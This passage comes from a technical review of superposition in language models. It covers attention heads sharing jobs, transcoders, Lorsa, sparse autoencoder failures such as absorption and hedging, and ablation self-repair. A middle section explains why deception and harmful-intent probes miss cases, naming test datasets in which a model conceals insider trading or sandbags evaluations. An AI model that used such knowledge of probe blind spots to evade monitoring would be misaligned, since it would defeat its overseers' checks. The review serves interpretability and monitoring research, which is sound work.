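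However, PCA showed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features nearby. These features also marked some piece of content as the relevant one. They were almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key weights mapped them close together. The same was true on the query side. By contrast, for the line-width head's year behaviour, the nearest features were all about years. In every answer-selection example the researchers examined, the OV circuit copied whatever was stored at the attended token.

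Their best guess is that this head has a single job, finding content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. That is a serious gap, since a vague enough description can make almost any list of jobs count as one.

The same difficulty affects estimates of how common polysemantic heads are. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reviewed every head in GPT-2 Small using sparse autoencoders and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. A qualitative review like this could easily count a head like the one for answer selection as polysemantic, and it could miss a head's second job if that job appears only on rare text.

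Sometimes an analyst can separate a head's two jobs without a dictionary, because the head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mostly in Pythia-2.8B. They calculated how much each head's output raised the score of the right answer, and divided this effect between the subject tokens ("The Colosseum") and the relation tokens ("is in the country of"). Some heads mainly extracted facts about the subject, such as Italy and Rome. Others mainly used the relation and promoted many countries, whatever the subject was. "Mixed heads" did both and added the results. A mixed head's attention map shows weight on both groups of tokens, but not that their contributions differ in kind. Chughtai and colleagues set the boundary between the types by convention, calling a head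 mixed if neither contribution is more than ten times the other.

### How heads could share a job

Anthropic's toy model of attention superposition, from the same notes of January 2024, has five jobs and two heads. Each job i has its own attention pattern A_i and its own OV matrix W_i. The network has to reproduce

ReLU(Σ_i A_i X W_i)

where X holds a random vector for each token. It learns a matrix M with two rows and five columns, which mixes the five patterns into two and also mixes the five OV matrices into two. If m_i is column i of M, the output before the ReLU is

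Σ_i (m_i · m_i) A_i X W_i + Σ_{i≠k} (m_i · m_k) A_i X W_k

The first sum contains the five jobs. The second is interference, in which the heads attend where job i requires but write what job k would write. Its size depends on the inner products between columns, just as interference between features depends on the inner products between their directions. With two heads, at most two columns can be mutually perpendicular, so the five jobs must overlap.

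After training, the columns formed a geometric arrangement much like those in the toy networks for features. This depended on the OV matrices being sparse, with mostly zero entries. With dense matrices, the researchers tended not to see superposition. Sparsity plausibly helps because a wrong term with a sparse matrix affects only a few entries of the output.

The toy model is given its attention patterns, so it skips the hardest part, which is computing them from queries and keys as a real head must. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on LessWrong, describes two heads that learned to compute their own patterns. The heads had to find the "signal" tokens in a sequence of numbers, and each learned a strict order of priority for attending to them. In one example, head 0's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1's was the reverse.

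| Signal tokens in the text | Head 0 attends to | Head 1 attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 |

Together the heads always attend to both tokens, but which head attends to 3 depends on the other token. Head 0 attends to 3 if the other token is 1 or 4, and head 1 does if it is 2. Someone who studied only one of these heads would see it sometimes ignore 3 for no obvious reason.

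There are also theoretical reasons to expect heads to share a job. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) constructs solutions that divide a signal among several heads to reduce interference in a narrow model, although heads that are too small fail. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a small transformer learned to attend from a handwritten character to its label earlier in the sequence and copy the label. The characters came from 12,800 classes, but the layer that did this had only eight heads. No head attended perfectly to the right label, and the heads behaved differently from each other on individual inputs. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store the rules for the many classes in superposition, but they call their evidence preliminary.

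### Evidence from real language models

In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported tests on an 18-layer language model. Their main tool was the multi-token transcoder, a sparse network that learns to predict the output of an attention layer. It has three parts:

1. At each token s, an encoder computes the activation f_i(s) of each feature i from the residual stream.
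2. Each feature has a list of weights ℓ_ih, one per head h, which combine the model's own attention patterns into a pattern for that feature. This pattern moves the feature's activation to later tokens: z_i(t) = Σ_s Σ_h ℓ_ih A_h(t, s) f_i(s).
3. A decoder adds up the features' output directions d_i, each scaled by z_i(t).

If heads share jobs, features should need weights on several heads. To test this, Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features and compared them with versions in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, the one-head versions usually needed two to four times as many active features. Their features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers say these results moderately increased their belief in attention superposition.

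Duplicated heads could produce part of the same result, so "moderate" seems right. Suppose three heads all copy the same word by induction. A feature with weights on all three captures their combined output, while the one-head version needs a separate feature for each. This would triple the number of active features even if each head were easy to understand alone. In the experiment, the induction features relied mostly on heads already known to perform induction. Duplication alone would not explain why the one-head features connected unrelated tokens, but it might if the duplicated heads also have other jobs.

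A second experiment looked at sharing between layers. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of all heads in layer 4, one on those in layer 10, and one on both sets together. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active latents as the other two combined. They take this as significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. The experiment does not show whether heads within one layer share a job. The result could also arise simply because information in the residual stream at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. If the value vectors in both layers contained exactly the same features, one shared latent would replace two and the count would fall by half.

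*Progress on Attention* reports more confidence that attention superposition exists across both heads and layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, wrote that they suspect it but "have no confirmed example in a real LLM". These statements are compatible because the transcoder comparison is a total over many features and doesn't show how heads divide any particular job. Luger and colleagues want to find a behaviour that is hard to understand in any one head but becomes clear when several are studied together. They would also like an attention counterpart to the Hebrew feature, hidden in the weak activations of many heads whose strong activations all seem to mean something else.

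A possible example appeared in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a month before Luger and colleagues' statement. The paper splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, so that any input needs as few pieces as possible. In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads, which is direct evidence that the boundaries between heads need not match the boundaries between jobs. One case study is attention to the previous token, but this is often easy to recognise in a single head's attention map, so it isn't the kind of hidden behaviour that Luger and colleagues are looking for. The model is also very small.

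### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

Multi-token transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they can show where information moves but not why the model attends there. Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns patterns of its own. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with thousands of units that act like small heads. Each unit h reads one direction v_h and writes one direction o_h:

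z_h(t) = Σ_s A_h(t, s) (v_h · x_s)

output at t = sum of z_h(t) o_h over the K units with the largest z_h(t)

where x_s is the layer's input at token s. Training minimises the difference from the original layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of each layer, with 128 of them active per token. This takes eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

The results include units that work together on arithmetic. For "36 + 62 =", three units respond to the first number. One is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other units identify 62 in the same way.

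He and colleagues also asked a language model to explain Lorsa's units and predict their behaviour from the explanations. They compared the scores with those of sparse autoencoders trained on the attention output of Pythia-160M. In 24 comparisons, Lorsa did better in six and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. So its units seem about as easy to interpret as the autoencoders' latents.

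They then estimated how many original heads are needed to account for 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M. About half the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more. The main text says only that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which matches the share that needs three or more. As with the transcoders, these numbers don't distinguish shared jobs from duplicated ones. For example, a unit that repeats the word "you" comes almost equally from two induction heads.

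Lorsa simplifies what a head writes much more than how it computes where to attend. When He and colleagues made the queries and keys narrower than in the original heads, the error rose sharply, so they kept the full width and let groups of units share a QK circuit (64 units per circuit in Pythia-160M, for example). The units in a group sometimes have no clear connection in meaning. Jermyn and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from matched pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. They could not closely reproduce the patterns with a reasonably small number of active features, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Matching queries to keys may need several dimensions at once.

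Most Lorsa units are also inactive, and Lorsa's error is higher than that of sparse autoencoders. The comparison is not quite fair, because an autoencoder receives the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to predict the layer's output from the layer's input.

### When the pieces are too small

Multi-token transcoders, Lorsa and sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs all give each unit a single output direction. This helps to separate a polysemantic head's jobs if those jobs use different directions, and to reunite a job spread over several heads if those heads write in the same direction. But some jobs need many directions. An induction head has to copy whichever word followed the current one earlier in the text, so its OV matrix must preserve the differences between thousands of words. A unit with one output direction can copy only one word or one kind of content.

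The result is visible in Lorsa, where He and colleagues list separate induction units for the token "ve", for last names, for abbreviations, for words after "and" or "with", and for Italian. Each is easy to interpret, but an analyst could mistake a single general mechanism for five. Luger and colleagues raise this objection to all three methods.

One remedy is to recombine related features. In the multi-token transcoders, many induction features had nearly identical weights on the heads, so Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by these weights. They expected small groups for simple rules that link specific tokens and large ones for copying. Instead, the group sizes formed a smooth continuum, however many groups they chose. There may be no natural point at which several narrow jobs become one broad one.

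They had also tried to let the training decide, by replacing an attention layer with many heads of flexible rank and penalising complexity. The penalty for each head was

(‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where ‖·‖ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Take β = 0.75 and let every singular value be 1. Ten unrelated rules cost 10 as separate heads but (10 × 10)^0.75 ≈ 32 in one head, so the penalty favours splitting them. An induction head that matches on ten properties and copies ten kinds of content also costs about 32. Splitting it into rank-one heads for every combination would cost 100, so here the penalty favours keeping it whole. In practice, some of the replacement heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and the researchers could not solve the training problems. They believe the approach could work with better training.

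### Training the model to attend less

Instead of decomposing a finished model, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change it. They add a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head, which is open with a probability that depends on the query and key:

G(t, s) = 1 with probability σ(q_t · k_s), otherwise 0

output at t = W_O Σ_s G(t, s) A(t, s) v_s

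where σ is here the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates, on the condition that the prediction error stays below a set limit. The training adjusts the strength of the penalty automatically. A closed gate transmits nothing at all, whereas ordinary attention gives every available token at least a small weight.

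In GPT-2, only 0.22% of connections remained open, far fewer than one per token in each head, and the prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% remained open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Draye and colleagues then ranked the heads by the effect of replacing each one alone, and kept the fewest top-ranked heads that could account for 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a letter from an earlier sequence, while the sparse version needed nine. On other tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

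These circuits belong to the new model, though. The additional training may have moved a job from many heads to a few, in which case the nine heads don't explain what the original 61 were doing. The comparison does show that GPT-2 can copy with far fewer heads at almost the same overall loss, so much of the spreading in the original may be redundancy rather than a shortage of heads. The sparse model is also easier to study, so someone who can choose which model to deploy may not need to explain the original. But fewer connections don't guarantee one job per head, because each head can still write in as many directions as before.

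## What mistakes follow when the overlap goes unnoticed?

A researcher who only wants to describe a model can leave some heads and neurons partly explained. Incomplete explanations are riskier for someone who relies on a probe to raise an alarm, or who switches off a neuron to remove a behaviour. Overlap can mislead both of them, but many errors that seem to come from overlap have simpler causes.

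### When a detector stays silent

A probe can miss an active feature because other active features lower the probe's readout below the threshold, as in the three-feature layout. Probes for harmful intent and deception miss many cases in unfamiliar data, though the published tests mostly suggest causes other than this interference.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On new requests from the collections used for training, the probes were right at least 98.8% of the time. On two unseen collections of harmful requests, they caught between 0% and 43%.

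Lower scores on all unfamiliar text can't fully explain such a drop, because harmful requests would then still rank above harmless ones, even if they fell short of the threshold. One probe on Gemma 3 27B instead flagged about 10% of the harmless requests in a new collection and none of the harmful ones in one of the unseen sets.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions into a different form, the probes classified 83% to 100% correctly. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. On familiar data, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases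 did nearly as well as the probes.

Wang and colleagues therefore blame the probes' errors on phrasing and vocabulary. A small nonlinear probe did about as badly on the rewritten requests as the linear probes did. This is weak evidence against overlap as the cause, because any classifier trained on the same examples can learn the same shortcut. Wang and colleagues also found that three of the models, when asked directly, recognised 96% to 99.8% of the requests in the unseen harmful sets. This shows that the models can identify harmful requests when prompted, but not that the activations used by the probes already contained that information.

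Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested that more directly in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a linear deception probe on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B, then tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.71 and 0.87 on two datasets about a model that conceals insider trading, and 0.61 on a third about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Linear probes trained on the new datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, even though they could use only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most.

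The retrained probes might have used cues specific to each new dataset, but Yoo and Skapars also tested a probe trained on the role-play data, using the new data only to choose which of the 100 directions it could use. With about 15 well-chosen directions, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging. A weighted sum could therefore recover most of the signal, and the original probe had weighted the wrong directions. Overlap might still explain some of the rest, especially on sandbagging.

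Wrong labels can also mislead a probe. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, collected "deceptive" answers by instructing Gemma 3 models to lie. In 29% to 41% of these examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway, so it may not have lied. The probe scored at least 0.998 on both the real lies and the correct answers, so it had probably learned to detect the instruction to lie. Such a probe could miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

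Kumar also asked the models to answer in styles such as pirate talk or sarcasm. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe's average AUROC fell to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on data that included four of the styles averaged 0.983 on four others. Kumar concludes that the original training data was too narrow and that style and deception are not more deeply entangled in larger models. The signal seems readable across styles, but the second experiment used a different layer, where the probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.92, so most of the recovery may have come from the change of layer.

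"Deception" may also be too broad a target for one probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best single probe improved the score by 0.032 over their baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites evidence that context can rotate the direction along which a model represents truth. If the direction turns by 60°, a probe fixed in the original direction picks up half the signal, and at 90° it picks up none, even though all the information is still in the model's activations.

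More varied training data helps a great deal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood and found that they transferred well to very different settings. Some of these probes were also much larger than linear ones, so the result doesn't rule out a contribution from overlap. None of these studies measured interference between features. When researchers identified a cause, it was usually the training data, the labels or a category that was too broad.

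Someone who relies on a probe can check for most of these problems:

- Fix the threshold in advance and report the share of cases missed on new kinds of data. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can stay high while a fixed threshold misses nearly everything.
- Compare the probe with a classifier that only counts words, and test it on pairs of texts that differ in meaning but not in form, or in form but not in meaning.
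- Read more than one token position. For one kind of missed request, *Before the Last Token* (2026) ruled out too narrow a probe and found that the signal seemed less exposed at the final token, where the probe was reading.
- Retrain on some of the new data. If only a nonlinear probe then works, and it fails on random labels, overlap becomes a serious possibility.

Attention maps can also lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that a word had no effect because its weight is low. Before drawing that conclusion, the analyst should remove or replace the word and see whether the output changes.

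### Edits that reach too far

Switching off a neuron affects every feature that uses it, even if the features' directions do not overlap. Take two features stored along perpendicular directions that both use both neurons:

A = (0.71, 0.71), B = (−0.71, 0.71)

When only A is on, A's readout is 1 and B's is 0. Setting neuron 1 to zero leaves (0, 0.71), so both readouts become 0.5. The edit removes half of A and makes B look half active, although B is off.

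Ait Hou and Hwa measured one case by replacing the activations of GPT-2 neurons with their averages, 142 neurons at a time. The table shows how this changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for two senses of 53 words.

| Neurons replaced | Change on sentences with sense 1 | Change on sentences with sense 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense 1 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense 2 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
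| Insensitive to the sense | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Only the 2.62 increase in perplexity stands out clearly, because replacing random neurons shifted perplexity by up to 0.64. The side effect is easier to see in single words. For "match", replacing the insensitive neurons in one layer damaged both senses about equally, while replacing selective neurons had an effect 5.5 times as specific to one sense. For "light", the effect was 12 times as specific.

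Ait Hou and Hwa found a similar pattern with ROME, which changes a fact stored in a model by editing an MLP block's weights. They tried to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word without affecting the other. Edits limited to selective neurons scored 0.540 for selectivity, compared with 0.519 for ordinary edits and 0.512 for edits limited to insensitive neurons. The improvement is small but statistically significant (p = 0.002).

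In all these cases, the edit accidentally changes how the model handles another meaning of the same word. The shared neurons probably respond to the word itself, so the experiments show that an edit spreads through shared neurons, but not that superposition is the cause. A more direct test would be to switch off the Pythia neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" and measure the effect on each phrase separately.

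An edit's side effects are easy to miss when the loss is averaged over ordinary text. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens in Bricken and colleagues' study. If an edit increased the loss on those tokens by 1 and left all others unchanged, the average loss would rise by only 0.0013. A careful user would test an edit separately on many kinds of text, including rare ones, and compare it with the same edit to random neurons. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that editing a sparse autoencoder latent may alter other behaviour even if the latent detects a concept well, so testing detection cannot replace testing the edit.

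An analyst should look at an attention head's maps on a wide range of text before switching the head off. Someone who disabled the "line width" head in Claude 3.5 Haiku based on its line-break maps would presumably also disturb how the model handles years and long words.

### Ablations that find nothing

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Suppose the right answer has a score of 5, and one head contributes 2 of that. If switching off the head causes a later head to add 1.6 more, the score falls only to 4.6. The ablation then suggests that the first head contributed 0.4 instead of 2.

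In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". A few attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the name. But when the researchers switched off all the name movers together, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed much less before took over most of the copying.

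One suspected cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off and so encourages a model to develop backups. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) then reported that later layers also compensate for missing attention layers in models trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found that models from several families compensate for the loss of single attention heads on ordinary text, though the compensation was incomplete and varied between inputs.

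Rushing and Nanda found that some of the compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a later component taking over. Before the final readout, a transformer rescales the residual stream vector to a roughly fixed size. If the vector is (3, 4), rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing a head that wrote (3, 0) leaves (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate rises from 0.8 to 1 only because the first is now 0.

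The more recent "Aunt Sally" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) supports the same conclusion, because Kamath and colleagues could intervene on far fewer heads once they froze the attention patterns of the others.

Compensation doesn't require overlapping representations, since a duplicate head is enough. It still matters to anyone looking for overlap, because a job spread over several heads and a job with a backup can look the same when an analyst switches off one head at a time: no single head seems to matter. Three checks can help:

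- Calculate how much the component adds directly to the output score, and compare this with the effect of removing it.
- Repeat the ablation with later components held at the values they had in the original run. If the effect becomes much larger, they were compensating.
- Draw the attention maps again after the ablation, look for heads whose patterns or contributions have changed, and then switch those off as well.

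### Interference that models share

Interference also affects the model itself. Suppose a later neuron reads feature A with a weight of 5 along A's direction, and the inner product of A's and B's directions is 0.1. The neuron then also reads feature B with a weight of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though nothing in the task connects B to that neuron. Research notes in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread call such connections "interference weights". They are real connections in the model, but the notes describe them as essentially noise that worsens the loss or at least doesn't improve it.

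*Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) reports that different models share part of the pattern in this noise, which would not be expected if the noise were random. The researchers compared pairs of features in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, and found pairs that seem unrelated in meaning but overlap in both. These shared overlaps also predicted how outputs would shift in larger models from other families, including Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

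The explanation is less certain than the finding. Gong and colleagues judged whether two features were related by comparing short descriptions written by a language model, and those descriptions can leave out a connection. Words that often occur together can have overlapping directions, as "Christmas" and "December" did in Prieto and colleagues' toy network, so models trained on similar text might share overlaps for reasons the descriptions leave out. When Gong and colleagues looked for less obvious relations between the paired features, they could explain only a minority of the pairs.

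They also changed single neurons in the two small models. Neurons connected to more features generally had a larger effect on the output. A few neurons connected to more than 500 features were an exception. Switching them off had less effect than switching off neurons with fewer connections, but amplifying them had a far greater effect. Someone who tested neurons only by switching them off would have dismissed some of the most influential ones.

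Repeating a probe test in a second model is a common way to check a surprising result, but both models may have the same overlap and produce the same false signal. A better check is to find the known feature directions that have the largest inner products with the probe's weights, then run the probe on text where those features are active and the target is absent.

Testers can also use the geometry to decide where to look for mistakes in the model's own answers. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that smaller angles between the representations of two concepts predict errors in combining them, both in an artificial task and in questions that take several steps. This correlation doesn't prove that interference caused any particular error, but it is a reason to test the concept pairs with the smallest angles first.

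## How do sparse dictionaries separate overlapping features, and where do they fail?

To know which features could disturb a probe or which ones an edit might damage, an analyst needs a list of the model's feature directions. Sparse dictionary learning tries to find these directions from the activations alone, without anyone naming the features in advance. It assumes that only a few features are active at a time. If so, reconstructing each activation vector should take fewer of the model's own directions than of any others.

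### One pass through a sparse autoencoder

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which processes an activation vector h in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a weighted sum for each latent i, adds a bias and replaces negative results with zero: a_i = ReLU(e_i · h + b_i).
2. A sparsity rule limits the activity. The top-k rule keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The L1 rule keeps all of them, but a penalty on their size enters the training loss.
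3. The decoder has a direction d_i for each latent and adds up the active ones: ĥ = c + Σ_i a_i d_i, where c is a constant vector.

With the L1 rule, training minimises the average over many tokens of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i a_i ‖d_i‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Top-k training needs only the squared error. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the L1 version in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They included the length ‖d_i‖ because the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by making a_i small and d_i long.

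The L1 penalty makes activations too small. If a latent has the right direction and the feature's true value is 1, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, where a is the latent's activation and λ is the penalty's weight. This loss is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Templeton and colleagues believe that this shrinkage significantly harms sparse autoencoders. The top-k rule avoids it, but limits every token to the same maximum number of active latents, however many features the token has.

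In the three-feature layout, with A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), training can find the right directions if most inputs have only one feature on. Most activation vectors then lie along three rays, and a decoder with one direction along each ray can rebuild any of these vectors with a single latent. A decoder with the directions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) could also rebuild B, but it would need two latents with a total activation of 1.37 instead of 1.

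Now suppose the SAE has learned A, B and C exactly and uses the same vectors as encoder weights, without biases or shrinkage.

| Features on | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Rebuilt vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

For A and B together, the SAE activates the right latents, but at half strength. Other encoder weights could give the right output for some of these inputs, but not all, because each latent's encoder is one weighted sum with a cutoff, which has the same limits as a linear probe. The last row has no reconstruction error, although the SAE misses all three features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the activations well and still get the features wrong.

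### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE describes what a vector contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but its target is different. It reads the vector that enters an MLP block and tries to predict the block's output:

MLP(h′) ≈ c + Σ_i ReLU(e_i · h′ + b_i) d_i

A transcoder replaces an MLP block's neurons with a larger number of sparsely active latents. An analyst can then calculate how strongly one latent drives a later one, at least along the direct path through the residual stream, by taking the inner product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder weights.

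In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoders had up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all of the model's MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

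Errors build up from layer to layer in such a replacement. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back in at every layer, so the output matches the original exactly. Their circuit diagrams show these corrections as "error nodes" with no inputs, so that part of the computation remains unexplained. They also warn that the replacement may produce the same output by a different mechanism, and check for this by changing latents in the original model.

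Crosscoders deal with features that a model writes in several layers. Suppose layers 5 and 6 each write half of a feature. Separate dictionaries for their outputs would contain two weak latents, and an analyst might not notice that they belong together. A crosscoder reads all the chosen layers into one shared list of latents u, then rebuilds each layer from that list:

u = σ(Σ_ℓ E_ℓ h_ℓ + b)

ĥ_ℓ = D_ℓ u

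where σ is the sparsity rule. Some versions instead predict later layers from earlier ones, or share the list between two models to find out how they differ.

None of these dictionaries fully explains how neurons process the features. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its inputs, so one feature's effect can depend on which others are present. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures this in a small model that writes children's stories. When the researchers kept only the largest feature at each neuron in a middle layer, they retained 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 63%. The penalty makes the features easier to study separately, but the 10% result suggests that an ordinary crosscoder's features act largely in combination.

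### Millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet

Before *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared in May 2024, researchers had mostly tested SAEs on small models, and it was unclear whether they would work on a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. They counted a latent as "dead" if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left about 12 million live latents in the largest.

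One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Russian, Japanese and several other languages, and also in images, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Another responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero and invalid function arguments, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

To test what the latents do, the researchers held them at chosen values while the model ran:

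- With the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.
- With the code-error latent at three times its maximum, the model predicted an error message for correct code. With a large negative value, it predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault.
- With a latent for functions that add numbers at five times its maximum, the model reported that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3.

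These effects closely fit the descriptions of the latents. But values several times the maximum never occur in normal use, so the tests show a direction's possible effects more than its usual ones. Setting a latent to zero is a better test of normal use. In one such test, the model completed "John feels" after John said he wanted to be alone. Of all the active latents, one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness had the largest effects on the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" when set to zero.

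The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Concepts that occurred more often in text were more likely to have their own latent. The chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. One would therefore expect a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens to need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features with these methods would take much more computation than training the model itself. A combination of other latents may still represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

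### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A larger dictionary also divides concepts that a smaller one keeps together. The 1-million dictionary had one San Francisco latent, the 4-million dictionary had two and the 34-million dictionary had eleven. This splitting happens because it lowers the loss. Suppose two kinds of text about San Francisco produce the vectors (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). A single latent along (1, 0) reconstructs either vector with a squared error of 0.04. Two latents, one along each vector, remove the error, and still only one is active at a time.

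The dictionary's size therefore partly determines whether San Francisco counts as one feature or eleven. If someone switches off one of the eleven latents and the model can still discuss the city, they have learned little about whether the model uses the concept.

Besides splitting, Shi and colleagues list two other failures, absorption and hedging. Absorption can happen when one feature implies another. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). Most words that start with S then produce (1, 0), and "short" produces (1, 1). The correct dictionary represents "short" with two latents whose activations total 2. But a dictionary with directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) uses only one latent for "short", with an activation of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly, so the sparsity penalty favours the incorrect dictionary.

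In the wrong dictionary, a latent seems to represent "starts with S" but does not activate on "short". Its top-activating examples would all start with S, so they would not reveal the exception. To find it, an analyst would have to test the latent on a list of words that start with S. Templeton and colleagues checked that their latents' strong activations matched the descriptions, but found it much harder to measure how reliably a latent activates when its concept is present.

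Hedging happens when a dictionary has too few latents and the features are correlated. Suppose feature A is always on, along (1, 0), and feature B is on half the time, along (0, 1). If the SAE has a single latent and no biases, the direction with the lowest average squared error is (0.85, 0.53), a mixture of the two. Its error is 0.19, compared with 0.5 for a latent that points along A. But when only A is on, the SAE reconstructs (0.72, 0.45), as if B were nearly half active.

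The features in both examples are perpendicular, so neither involves overlap. The errors come from the SAE's objective and size, so they could appear even if a model had no superposition. Adding a second latent would fix the hedging example, but spare latents create more opportunities for splitting and absorption.

### Different latents from different seeds

If a dictionary recovered the model's own features, training it again from different random starting weights should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of latents recurred between two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites this result and counts a latent as recurring if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of a latent in the other dictionary.

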